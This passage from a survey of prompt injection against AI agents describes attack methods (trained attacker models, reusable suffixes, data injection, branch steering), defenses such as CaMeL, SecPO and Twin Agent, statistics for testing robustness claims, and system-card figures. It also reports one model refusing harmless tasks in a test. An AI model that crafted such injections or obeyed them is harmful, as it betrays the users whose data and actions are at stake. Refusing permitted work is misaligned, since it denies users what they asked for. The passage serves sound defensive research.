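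New goals don't seem to have been harder to achieve than the single goal in the first test. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, success was far higher in the second test, which suggests that the choice of goals and tasks affected the results more than retargeting did. The paper doesn't report how well the fixed instruction worked without the suffix on the eight pairs, so the suffix may not have contributed to some of the successes.

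Reusing the attacks across domains also made them easier to notice, because a user whose request fails may look into what happened. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed only 6.7% of users' tasks while under attack, down from 50.0%. In the first test, by contrast, the agents completed about as many tasks as usual on most of the models.

During training, AutoInject repeatedly produced suffixes that contained the same religious word and otherwise made little sense. The researchers tested the five most common on all 949 pairs in AgentDojo. The best one succeeded on 70 pairs (7.4%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with about five for the direct instruction alone. It succeeded on 53 pairs with GPT-4o-mini, compared with about 30, and on only two with GPT-5-nano, compared with about 15. The suffix was therefore worth reusing against Gemini 2.5 Flash but of little or no use against some other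 models. These comparisons assume that the suffix was added to the direct instruction. If it was added to the longer template, which succeeded 23.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any suffix, it made the attack on that model worse.

The researchers suspect that the pattern came from the example suffixes in the attack model's prompt, which Claude had written for them, rather than from training. A known-string filter could easily block it, since the odd word appears in all five variants.

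### Training the attacker once

An attacker can reuse a model that writes injections instead of reusing a text. RL-Hammer, a 2025 method, trains such a model by rewarding it for successful injections. It also trains against an undefended model, where injections succeed more often. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr compared RL-Hammer with their suffixes on the eight pairs. RL-Hammer had trained on 114 banking cases, and it did worse than the suffixes on four of the five models. It did better on GPT-5-nano, with a 25.0% success rate, but it succeeded only on the two banking pairs and not on the six from other domains.

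Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) built a later system, *PISmith*, that generalizes much better. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning stalls against strong defenses because the attack model starts repeating the few texts that have worked. PISmith rewards variety when the outputs become too uniform and gives extra weight to rare successes. Its attack model trains on only 100 question-answering examples and can then write injections for new tasks and goals without further training.

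In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a PISmith attacker against a version of Meta-SecAlign built on Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model. The attacker wrote ten injections for each of 1,024 new cases, and at least one worked in 94.0% of the cases. As with PIMiner's library of strategies, the effort needed for K goals is L + K × s, but here L is the training and s is ten attempts. The goals were to make the model produce certain text, such as an extra sentence in its answer, which is easier than making an agent take several actions. Yin and colleagues also report strong results on AgentDojo, against agents running on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano.

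### The defenders' replies in 2026

Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, two of Meta-SecAlign's designers, have since worked on two replacements for it. The first, SecOPD, trains the model with feedback on each token. DPO treats a whole answer as good or bad, even though a hijacked model often does the user's task and then adds what the attacker wanted. In SecOPD, the model answers an input that contains an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model scores the answer's tokens based on the same input without the injection. Tokens that belong to the user's task score well, and those that only the injection could explain score badly.

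Peng and colleagues compared SecOPD with Meta-SecAlign and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that gives one reward per whole answer. SEP is a set of text tasks with inserted instructions.

| Training method | SEP, static | AgentDojo, static | SEP, PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 26.7% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 0.7% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 4.7% | 9.0% |

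On the static AgentDojo test, GRPO looks like the best defense, and Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD seem nearly equal. Under PISmith, SecOPD does far better than the other two. Part of this difference could come from the tasks, because the PISmith tests used SEP instead of AgentDojo. But even on SEP, the static results understate how badly Meta-SecAlign and GRPO do against an attacker that has trained against them.

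SecOPD's 9.0% did not carry over to another kind of adaptive attack, the search from *The Attacker Moves Second*. When Chen, Peng and colleagues ran that search on SEP, it succeeded against SecOPD in 86.7% of cases. A defense that resists one adaptive attack can therefore still fail against another.

The paper's own defense, SecPO, changes Meta-SecAlign in two ways. First, it changes the loss. DPO discourages the model from moving far from the original model's behavior on injected inputs, but the original model obeys injections. SecPO replaces π_ref(y | x) with π_ref(y | x_clean), the original model's probability for the same answer without the injection. Second, SecPO trains on stronger attacks. For each training example, an automated search makes 240 attempts to find an injection that beats the current version of the model, and the model then trains on the best one.

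On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the search attack succeeded 89.1% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Training on the stronger attacks reduced this to 29.2%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 12.3%. Swapping the stronger attacks into SecOPD's training set, with everything else unchanged, reduced the search attack's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4%. These results support the idea that Meta-SecAlign had been trained on too few kinds of carrier. They also fit the prediction by Nasr and colleagues that such training works only if it includes attacks optimized against the model during training. However, the defenders found that attacks saved from one model's training also helped another model.

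On AgentDojo, the search attack succeeded in 7 of 80 cases (8.8%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4–17%) against the SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B. It succeeded in 78.8% of cases against the Meta-SecAlign version and 81.3% against the undefended model. The SecPO version completed as many ordinary tasks as the undefended model. The defenders ran these tests themselves, but one of them, Chawin Sitawarin, had built the original search attack. Other teams have not yet had much time to attack the model, and Chen, Peng and colleagues don't consider prompt injection solved.

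SecPO also raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. The $34.90 average covers only seven successes and leaves out the searches that failed, so the true cost per success is much higher. The attacks that still work often present the attacker's action as a necessary part of the user's task. In one, a project's README file, which tells developers how to use the code, falsely listed extra, insecure code as a requirement for passing the tests. Wording that depends so much on the task may be hard to reuse, as with the injections that beat GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' experiments.

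Another reply, *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), describes a single illustrative case in which RL-Hammer learned to make an undefended Llama model transfer $500 but failed against the newly trained version.

### Asking before acting

While testing AutoInject, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, resisted in a different way, by consistently asking for clarification before they acted. AgentDojo is designed for agents that act at once, so the researchers could not measure a success rate for these models. They suggest that training models to confirm sensitive actions may be an effective defense.

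The value of asking the user for confirmation would depend on how often the agent asks and what the user can see. An agent that requests approval for every step saves little work, and people who approve dozens of harmless requests may stop reading them. An injection that disguises a payment as part of the user's task could also make the confirmation request look routine. Confirmation would help most if the request named the exact action, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer, so the user could compare it with what they originally asked for.

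## Defenses that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Filters and trained models try to stop an agent from obeying injected text, which raises C, the effort of finding a working carrier. Other defenses assume that some carrier will eventually work, so they limit the actions it could lead to. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. How well such a design defends against a retargetable attack depends on which payloads it rules out.

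### A plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the agent between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and controls the tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges a flaw that CaMeL's designers found in this scheme. If the user wants to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes, an injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead.

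CaMeL addresses this by keeping track of where every value came from. Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model, which has only this request and the descriptions of the tools, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified from Willison's example, it looks like this:

```
message = get_last_email()
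address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line:

1. It fetches the email, stores it as `message` and labels it untrusted, because a stranger could have written it.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The interpreter labels `address` untrusted too, because it comes from `message`.
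3. Before sending anything, it runs a policy, a small function that inspects the call and the labels of its arguments and either allows or denies it. Here the policy allows an email only to an address the user already trusts. For any other address, the system can ask the user.

An instruction in the email to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program has no line that deletes files and the quarantined model can't add one. If the injection substitutes the attacker's address, the third step catches it.

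The labels also record who may read a value, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the stricter label. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give an example for a closely related design: if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. They write the check on a tool call f with arguments a₁, …, aₙ as

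ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓ_i ⊑ π_i for every i,

where ℓ is the label of the context in which the agent chose the call, ℓ_i is the label of argument a_i, and π_f and π_i are the limits that the policy sets. The sign ⊑ means that a label stays within the limit.

### A guarantee about actions

None of these steps requires anyone to recognize an attack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the central property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data may influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one. This holds even for unrecorded carriers and payloads nobody has thought of. Like the rule against user names longer than 256 bytes, control-flow integrity rules out a precisely defined behavior.

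AdvAgent made an agent type "NVIDIA" when the user had asked for Microsoft shares. Under CaMeL, the program would already contain "Microsoft", taken from the user's request, before the agent opened the page, so injecting another company's name would have no effect. But if the user had asked for whichever stock an adviser's email recommends, the name would come from untrusted text and the attacker could change it.

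CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user, the tools and the tool descriptions can be trusted, so it doesn't cover SEAL's attack, which uses a malicious tool description. The guarantee also depends on the software implementing the design correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that other researchers found CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value labeled trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition.

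### Fewer completed tasks

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) lists CaMeL's published results on GPT-4o beside its own measurements of an undefended agent. Hu, Jacob and colleagues ran CaMeL on Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Twin Agent* (2026). Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent delegates work to other agents, each running CaMeL without policies.

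| Study | Model | Harmless tasks completed, without and with CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, without and with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | GPT-4o | 83.0% and 53.6% | 57.7% and 0% |
| Hu and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% and 30.9% | 41.5% and 0% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% and 38.1% | 36.1% and 0.5% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% and 73.2% | 0% and 0% |
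| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% and 53.6% | 1.5% and 0% |

Other reported completion rates for CaMeL on AgentDojo range from 67% to about 30%. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites the 67% figure from the original work. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. These tests used different models and settings. For example, Hu and colleagues allowed the planner three attempts instead of ten, which they say lowered completion from about 35% to 30.9%.

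The loss in task completion seems to shrink as models improve at planning, from 40 percentage points for GPT-4.1 to 13 for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognized a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. But these runs had no policies, so the measured losses don't include tasks that a policy would have blocked. In its designers' tests, CaMeL also used 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an undefended agent.

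The zeros in the last column are weak evidence by themselves because the attacks were static. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also scored 0% on GPT-4o by using a language model to remove suspicious text from tool outputs, while their agent completed 74.1% of tasks. They take this as a sign that the benchmark is too easy. The case for CaMeL rests on its design, which would be the same against an adaptive attack.

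Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing completion rates is unfair to agents that label data and check each call against a policy, because a careful company would make an undefended agent ask for approval before every action with consequences, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when a check fails. In their tests on AgentDojo with o3-mini, the undefended agent needed 48.2 approvals on average for the tasks it completed. FIDES, one such design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), needed 18.8 at a similar completion rate. With no approvals at all, the undefended agent could complete 24.3% of tasks and FIDES 50.1%. A version that tells the planner about the policies in advance reached 59.1%.

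### False values in permitted actions

An attacker who can't add an action can still try to corrupt the data that a permitted action uses. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, study attacks that make a stranger's text look like data the agent has reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender. They write the agent's input as an instruction I, trusted data D_T and untrusted data D_U, to which the attacker adds D_A. An ordinary injection succeeds when

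LLM(I, (D_T, D_U‖D_A)) ≈ LLM(I‖D_A, (D_T, D_U)),

meaning that the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of the instruction. Data injection succeeds when

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U‖D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T‖D_A, D_U)).

Here the agent carries on with the user's task but relies on false facts. Choi and colleagues added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against GPT-5.2:

| Defense | Data injections succeeding | Harmless tasks completed |
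|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| IsolateGPT (plans first, then executes) | 40.7% | – |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% | – |
| CaMeL, normal setting | 23.1% | – |
| Progent (permission rules) | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict setting | 0% | 36.5% |

Ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time against the same undefended model, so a developer who tested only those would have concluded that the agent was nearly safe.

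CaMeL's normal setting should have done much better than having no policies. Choi and colleagues traced the failure to a bug that dropped the untrusted label when the quarantined model extracted a value, so the policies weren't triggered. The strict setting also tracks indirect influence, such as a value that depends on which branch the program took. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended one. Some of the successful attacks in the table caused wrong answers to the user instead of harmful actions, so the percentages don't measure damage.

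False data can also push a program down the wrong branch. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Because the planner can't look at the screen, it has to prepare for many situations. Its programs contained an average of about 40 conditional branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it because its program had a branch for dismissing such notices. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies help little here, because the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site depending on what is under the pointer.

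### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Some requests can't be turned into a complete program in advance. If a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list in an email, the actions depend on what is on the list. Similarly, when tasks failed in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, it was mostly because the need for another step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, and by then the program could not change.

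FIDES lets the planner read untrusted text if it has to, but from then on the whole context counts as untrusted and actions with consequences need approval. Kolluri and colleagues add the option of asking the user to vouch for the text itself. An email with ten items to complete then needs one approval instead of ten. But a user who vouches for an email also vouches for any payload hidden in it.

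Untrusted text can also become an instruction when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent read a database of job applicants, another coordinated, and a third sent the messages. The coordinator pasted a summary of the applicants into its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so an injection in the database got it to email the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent had followed its own plan. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped the few attacks that had still succeeded in their tests, but it lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate from 73.2% to 66.0%.

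Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, which CaMeL's designers list as a limitation. A policy that checks one call at a time can't easily express a rule about the whole run, such as requiring the agent to close every security ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check such rules against the program before any tool runs.

### Short hints instead of a fixed plan

Twin Agent, the design by Hu and colleagues, replaces the fixed plan with short hints passed from one agent to another. An Explore Agent reads everything but can't take privileged actions. Only a Safe Agent, which doesn't read the untrusted text, can take those. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters about what to do next. A detector screens each hint.

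Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 software bugs in which the bug report, written by a stranger, contained an injection. Without a defense, GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs, and 97.0% of the attacks succeeded. When the acting agent received nothing from the report, it fixed no bugs. Twin Agent fixed 62.5%, and no attack succeeded. On AgentDojo, Twin Agent completed 62.9% of tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. In the chat domain, however, it completed 66.7%, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent. In the bug-fixing tests, it cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent.

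In an adaptive test, the team optimized malicious hints against the Safe Agent and planted text that made the Explore Agent forward them in every case. The Safe Agent carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 cases (4.7%). When the team reran those 11 cases five times each, the attack failed every time, so an attacker would need luck or many attempts.

Twin Agent restricts the carrier much more than the payload. The Safe Agent keeps all its powers, and a command to delete a file easily fits into 100 characters. The design relies on the assumption that no carrier short enough to fit beside the payload can both evade the detector and get a strong model to follow the payload. Hu and colleagues support this assumption with experiments but offer no formal guarantee. The carriers in *Neural Exec* were only 20 tokens long, though they worked on much weaker models. If someone found a carrier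 of that length for a current model, attackers could immediately use it with any short payload.

### Permissions and confirmation

The simplest way to rule out a payload is to withhold the tool it needs. An agent that summarizes web pages but has no tool for sending messages can't leak data by email, whichever carrier the attacker uses. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that recommends designs like this, which deliberately prevent an agent from performing arbitrary tasks.

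Permissions can also restrict a tool's arguments, as Progent does, for instance by allowing payments only to known accounts. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Progent let through about as many data injections as CaMeL's faulty normal setting, and the agent still completed 81.4% of tasks. The attacks that got through used arguments that the rules did not restrict. Tighter rules would block more of them, but writing and maintaining rules for many tools takes a lot of work.

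Confirmation works only if users read the requests, and many don't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the confirmation prompt gave too little information to judge the action's effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

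Even an attentive user can lack the facts needed to judge an approval request. Choi and colleagues found that coding agents asked for approval before merging a malicious change, but made the change look safe by justifying it with reasoning based on the false data. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. CaMeL's labels record where each value came from, and displaying this in the approval prompt would give the user information the attacker can't easily fake.

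### Which payloads are left

The reminder to Bob makes the differences concrete. Suppose the latest email contains a carrier that works every time, and the attacker may choose any payload. Working through the designs gives these outcomes:

| Payload | Only email tools permitted | CaMeL's plan, no policies | CaMeL's plan and trusted-address policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's files | blocked | blocked | blocked |
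| Forward the inbox to a stranger | possible | blocked | blocked |
| Send the reminder to a stranger | possible | possible | blocked unless the user approves |
| Send the reminder to the wrong colleague | possible | possible | possible |

Twin Agent would make all four less likely and exclude none.

The payload in the last row still works because the user trusts the colleague's address, and the policy cannot detect that it isn't Bob's. The damage here is a misdirected reminder. If the user had asked the agent to send Bob a file of salaries, the same gap would be serious, and an attacker with a retargetable carrier could choose a payload that exploits it. Counting the blocked payloads would not reveal this, so a defender needs to ask how much harm the worst remaining payload could do.

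## Testing a robustness claim when carrier and payload vary separately

Most attack success rates are averages over a list of complete attacks. A defender needs to know two things that such an average combines: how hard it is to find a working carrier, and how many goals that carrier then serves. A tester can separate them by choosing carriers and payloads independently and trying every combination. The results form a table with a row for each carrier and a column for each payload. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

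| | Send a file to a stranger | Delete a file | Change a payment | Post in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier A | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carrier B | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Carrier C | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Carrier D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column should be a different goal. Rewordings of one goal belong in the same column, because otherwise a carrier could seem to work for 20 goals when it works for one goal phrased 20 ways. The user's task and the surrounding text should vary within each cell, so that a result doesn't depend on one web page.

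An attack can also fail because the agent can't carry out the payload or would refuse it from anyone. To detect this, the tester can first have the user ask for each action directly, as Edelman and colleagues did in their role-spoofing experiments. A payload that fails even then can't be used to measure how well the agent resists the carriers.

### Average, best carrier and reach

Let s_ij be the success rate of carrier i with payload j, for I carriers and J payloads. Three figures summarize the table:

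average = (1/IJ) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij
best carrier = max_i (1/J) Σ_j s_ij
reach = max_i (number of payloads with s_ij ≥ t) / J

Reach is the share of harmful actions that an attacker can trigger with one carrier at a success rate of at least t. In the example, the average success rate is 21%, the best carrier succeeds 80% of the time, and the reach at t = 50% is 100%.

Suppose instead that each of the four carriers succeeded 85% of the time with one payload, a different one for each carrier, and never with the others. The average would again be 21%, and some carrier would still work for every goal. But the best carrier would also succeed only 21% of the time, and the reach would be 25%. An attacker with four goals would need four carriers instead of one.

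The average gives failed carriers as much weight as successful ones, so it can be low even when one carrier reaches every goal. It measures how often an attacker would succeed by picking a carrier at random, but a real attacker who has found carrier B will stop using the other three.

The threshold t should depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If a cell has a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. For an action that can't be undone, such as a large bank transfer, even 1% may be too high. A defender should also list which actions the best carrier reached, since a reach of 10% is serious if it includes such a transfer.

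Choosing the best carrier after seeing the results exaggerates its success rate. If ten carriers all had a true success rate of 10% and the tester tried each carrier once with each of 20 payloads, the highest measured rate would average about 21% by chance. The tester can avoid this by picking the best carrier using half of the payloads and reporting its success rate on the other half.

### Four held-out tests

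A carrier or payload is held out if nobody used it to build or tune the defense. Besides a replay of old attacks, a robustness claim needs at least three static tests: one with a held-out carrier and a known payload, one with a known carrier and a held-out payload, and one with both held out. It also needs an adaptive test, since defenses that passed static tests have often failed against attacks developed to beat them.

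| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Known carrier, new payload | Whether the defense still works after the attacker changes the goal |
| New carrier, known payload | Whether it works when a familiar goal arrives in an unfamiliar way |
| New carrier, new payload | Whether it works when neither part resembles its examples |
| Carrier developed against the defense | Whether a search can find a way past it |

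A filter that lists carriers would pass the first test and could fail the second. The system prompt leakage detector described earlier shows the opposite risk. Its test used new families of attacks but only one goal, so its high score doesn't support a claim about new goals.

The adaptive test should also vary the carrier and payload separately. The attacker can develop a carrier using some payloads, and the tester can then run it unchanged with others. If the carrier also works with the new payloads, the attacker can choose among several goals after one successful search. If it works only with the payloads used in the search, the defense has still failed, but it has at least limited the attacker to fixed attacks.

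How a developer splits attacks between training and testing matters as much as how many attacks there are. Suppose a collection combines 50 carriers with 20 payloads, and the developer sets aside a random fifth of the 1,000 attacks for testing. A test attack has a new carrier only if the other 19 attacks with that carrier also land in the test set, and the probability of that is below one in a trillion. The developer would report success on "unseen attacks" without having tested any unseen carrier. Setting aside every attack that uses ten of the carriers fixes this, provided that none of those ten is a light rewrite of a carrier in the training data.

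### How pooling hides a weakness

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks that combine a known carrier with a new payload, but only 40% of those that combine a new carrier with a known payload. The test set has 900 attacks of the first type and 100 of the second:

| Attacks | Number | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known carrier, new payload | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| New carrier, known payload | 100 | 40 | 60 |
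| Pooled | 1,000 | 931 | 69 |

The pooled detection rate is 93.1%, although an attacker with a new carrier gets through 60% of the time. If w is the share of attacks with known carriers, the pooled rate is

0.99w + 0.40(1 − w).

The same detector would score 69.5% on a test with equal numbers of attacks using known and new carriers, and 97.8% if 98% of the attacks used known carriers. A developer can therefore raise the score without improving the detector by adding thousands of payload variants to a few old carriers.

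### Trials that share a carrier

Suppose a tester runs 10 carriers with 20 payloads each, and all 200 attacks fail. If the trials are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 200 trials, the rule gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the success rate.

But the trials aren't independent, because each carrier appears in 20 of them. If a carrier fails to make the agent obey one payload, it will probably fail with the next as well. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two trials with the same carrier. When ρ is 0, one outcome gives no information about the other, and when it is 1, a carrier succeeds with all its payloads or none. With m trials per carrier, the n trials carry about as much information as

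n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ρ = 0.5 this gives 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 19. The rule of three then puts the upper limit near 16%, so the same 200 failures are compatible with a true success rate ten times as high as the simple calculation allows.

Adding payloads to the same ten carriers barely helps, since even 2,000 payloads per carrier, or 20,000 trials, would give only as much information as 20 independent trials. Testing 40 carriers with five payloads each would keep the total at 200 trials but raise the effective number to 67, lowering the limit to 4.5%. But five payloads are too few to measure reach well, so a tester could start with many carriers and a few payloads, then try a long list of goals on the carriers that work.

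When every attack fails, the results don't vary, so they can't be used to estimate ρ. The estimate has to come from other data, such as the same attacks on the agent without its defense or on an earlier model. Even that estimate may be too low, because a defense that stops nearly all carriers but misses one completely would produce a higher correlation than in the undefended agent. It is safer to report the limit for a range of ρ values. For the 200 failures, the limit is about 4% if ρ is 0.1 and 27% if ρ is 0.9.

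The formula also ignores the dependence between results that share a payload. Each payload appears with all ten carriers, so an action that the agent can't perform will fail with every one, which further reduces the information in the results.

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for delayed attacks, tests injections that make an agent save an instruction in its memory or schedule and act on it in later sessions. Each attack is followed by five sessions. The saved file doesn't change between sessions, so the agent receives almost the same input every time, and counting five trials would overstate the evidence. Xu and colleagues count each of these attacks once, as a success if any of the five sessions triggers it, and compute intervals by resampling whole attacks. For GPT-5.4, the overall success rate is 11.9%, with an interval of 6–19%.

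In one test, a warning in the system prompt reduced the successes on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to zero in 66 delayed attacks. If the attacks are independent, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 4.5% on the success rate. But the benchmark has only 12 scenarios. If the 66 attacks are spread evenly across them and the correlation ρ within a scenario is 0.5, they carry about as much information as 20 independent trials, and the limit rises to 15%. The runs without the warning could give a better estimate of ρ, because the same attacks succeeded in 10.0% of those runs through the schedule and 22.2% through the memory.

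### What system cards report

Developers publish many of their robustness claims in system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and risks that accompany its release. Anthropic's cards divide prompt injection by surface, the kind of tool through which the agent meets the attack. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers external red teaming, coding, computer use and browser use. It calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their card also has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

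An earlier card shows that attack success depends on the surface and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, even with 200 attempts. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without the additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

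These figures also show that attempts can depend strongly on one another. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight would be enough to reach about 79%. The attackers needed 200, presumably because some scenarios were easy and in others almost every attempt failed. It would therefore have been badly wrong to multiply the single-attempt rate by the number of attempts, or to treat the 200 attempts as 200 separate pieces of evidence.

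The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites success rates of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8 for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. Whether 0.41% is reassuring depends on what it measures. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, attackers almost always failed. If it is the success rate per attempt, and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed 56% of the time.

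*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the external benchmark that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Across 19 scenarios, the success rate of attacks on Mythos Preview was 0.1% for one attempt and still near zero for 100. This is a stronger result than a low rate for single attempts. But 19 scenarios are a small sample of what agents do, and the sample would be even less varied if they all used the same few carriers.

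OpenAI relies more on an automated attacker, GPT-Red, a model it trained through self-play to find attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes an update to the GPT-5.6 card from August 3, 2026. GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol and 2.94% on Luna, a smaller model. TechRepublic notes that these are averages over OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in a real product.

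According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection and 99.99% robust to direct injection. If robustness is the share of attacks that fail, about 29 of every 1,000 indirect attacks succeed. The percentage would be the same whether these were 29 unrelated attacks, each suited to one situation, or one carrier that worked with 29 payloads, which would be much more useful to an attacker.

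Testing of GPT-5.6 came closer to a search for reusable attacks. Penligent, a security company, reports that four outside organizations spent more than a month looking for attacks that generalized across examples, and that OpenAI mitigated what they found before launch. But the testers were looking for jailbreaks, and fixing the ones they found doesn't give a rate for the ones they missed. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

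PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* states that it is the only known benchmark in which any attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result. If the statement is true, the model had resisted every attack in known benchmarks until PromptArmor tested it with a different set.

Surfaces need separate figures for the same reason that carriers do. NeuralTrust, another security company, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 for robustness on connectors but 0.910 on function calling, the surface where many agents do their work. An average of the two would be higher than the function-calling score, which is the one that matters to someone building such an agent.

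### How MetaPI builds goals and attacks

A table of carriers and payloads needs a list of harmful actions that isn't limited to what the tester happened to think of. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) generates the list automatically. Its toolkit, MetaPI, turns existing tests of how well agents do ordinary work into tests of prompt injection.

It first runs the agent on a harmless task and records every step. A language model then identifies the recorded actions that change something and that the task requires, such as sending a payment request. It traces which information each action depended on and who wrote it. A writer is a participant if the task relies on their text, or a bystander if the agent merely comes across it.

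Which goals count as attacks depends on whether the party behind them is a bystander or a participant in the task. A bystander has no legitimate role, so any harmful goal counts. A participant may influence some facts, so a goal counts only if it exceeds their authority. A company may change the amount on its own bill, so that isn't an injection even if the agent then pays more, but an unrelated email that changes the amount paid is. A job candidate may list qualifications but may not state that the personnel department has approved the hire.

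In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to request money from friends who haven't paid for a dinner. Stephen has already paid, and the attack goes into the note on his payment. One goal is to make the agent request $300 instead of $31 from another friend. Wang and colleagues call this action deflection, because it alters a step the agent would take anyway. Another goal is to make the agent send Stephen the user's password, which they call action injection because it adds a step. Wherever possible, the success rule checks for a particular tool call with particular arguments.

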